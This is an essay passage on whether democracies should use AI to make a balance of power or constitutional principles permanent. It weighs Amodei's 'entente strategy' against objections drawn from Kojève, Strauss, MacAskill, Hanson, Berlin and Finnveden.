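In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes how democracies could use AI to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He observes that the triumph of liberal democracy that Fukuyama wrote about "hasn't happened yet", and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy, because it can also improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore recommends an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of advanced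 chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy, until even its worst adversaries found it better to stop competing. If this worked, the result might be what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up.

The plan would lock in the balance of power between countries, but not their constitutions. Amodei hopes that better health, education and access to information would help democracy within each country, although he finds this hard to predict. He suggests that AI could monitor violations of basic rights, "making constitutions more self-enforcing", but he does not propose letting machines govern.

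The coalition's governments and the companies that build the AI, including Amodei's own, would make the main decisions. Amodei says they would have to be "extraordinarily wise" in balancing threats and rewards. People in other countries would have no vote on the terms, which their governments would accept under pressure. In Kojève's account, the master finds that recognition is worth little when it comes from someone who had no real choice.

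A more serious problem is that the coalition's members might not remain democracies. V-Dem stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy in 2025. If the leading member became an autocracy after gaining a lasting military advantage, it would keep the advantage. In the real 1991, Russia kept its nuclear weapons and China was free to grow, which made the winners' lead temporary but also gave other countries some protection against them. An eternal 1991 would remove much of this protection, and Strauss feared a world tyrant for a similar reason. Amodei could answer that an autocracy may gain the same advantage if democracies do not. This is a good argument for preventing an autocratic lead, but not for making a democratic one permanent.

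### What to fix and what to leave open

MacAskill thinks people may have to make some institutions permanent to keep other questions open, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". If nobody sets limits, the ideologies that produce the greatest military power may suppress the rest. He suggests protecting certain forms of free speech and using international norms or laws to keep any one country from becoming too populous. Humanity could then spend centuries on a "long reflection" about what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. According to a summary of his recent essays, he thinks the best possible future is a very narrow target, which gives him a reason to be patient.

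Hanson replies that any power strong enough to restrain countries in this way could impose its own values permanently, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. Schliesser argues in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) that MacAskill pays too little attention to individual conscience. Hanson's objection is more damaging, because a long reflection would need a guardian for centuries, and somebody would have to restrain that guardian.

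Anyone who believes that liberal democracy is the final form of government has an obvious reason to make it permanent. If no better principle exists, permanence would protect liberal democracy from would-be dictators and from the bored citizens Fukuyama worried about, apparently without ruling out anything better. But it is hard to make a principle permanent without also preserving the institutions of the time. If Hegel could have made his state permanent in 1820, its hereditary monarch and its exclusion of women from politics would have become permanent too.

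MacAskill compares using AI to preserve a constitution's original meaning with calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American one. Madison owned slaves all his life, and an AI faithful to the founders' views could preserve their moral errors too. Someone who believes that history has an end should therefore want to fix the principle and let people change the institutions. But a principle as general as "all are free" leaves it largely unclear what the AI should enforce, and more detailed instructions would settle questions that later generations may understand better. Fukuyama himself thinks that political orders come from trial and error, which is a reason to let people keep experimenting.

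A pluralist like Berlin would object to making any compromise between conflicting goods permanent. If a machine enforced a school-leaving age of sixteen forever, it would impose one generation's answer to the Amish dispute on everyone born later. But different ways of life cannot survive under a ruler determined to destroy them, so pluralists could accept a permanent ban on slavery and permanent rights to leave a community and to remove a government without violence.

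Believers in finality could accept the same short list, but both groups would still have to decide whether voters may repeal it. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic voting. This would protect people from a coup, but not from a majority like the one in the German parliament that gave Hitler his powers in 1933. Protections that no majority can repeal need an enforcer stronger than any electorate, and voters could not dismiss that enforcer if it were a faulty machine. Until people can check such a machine as reliably as they can vote out a government, it is safer to let voters keep the power of repeal.
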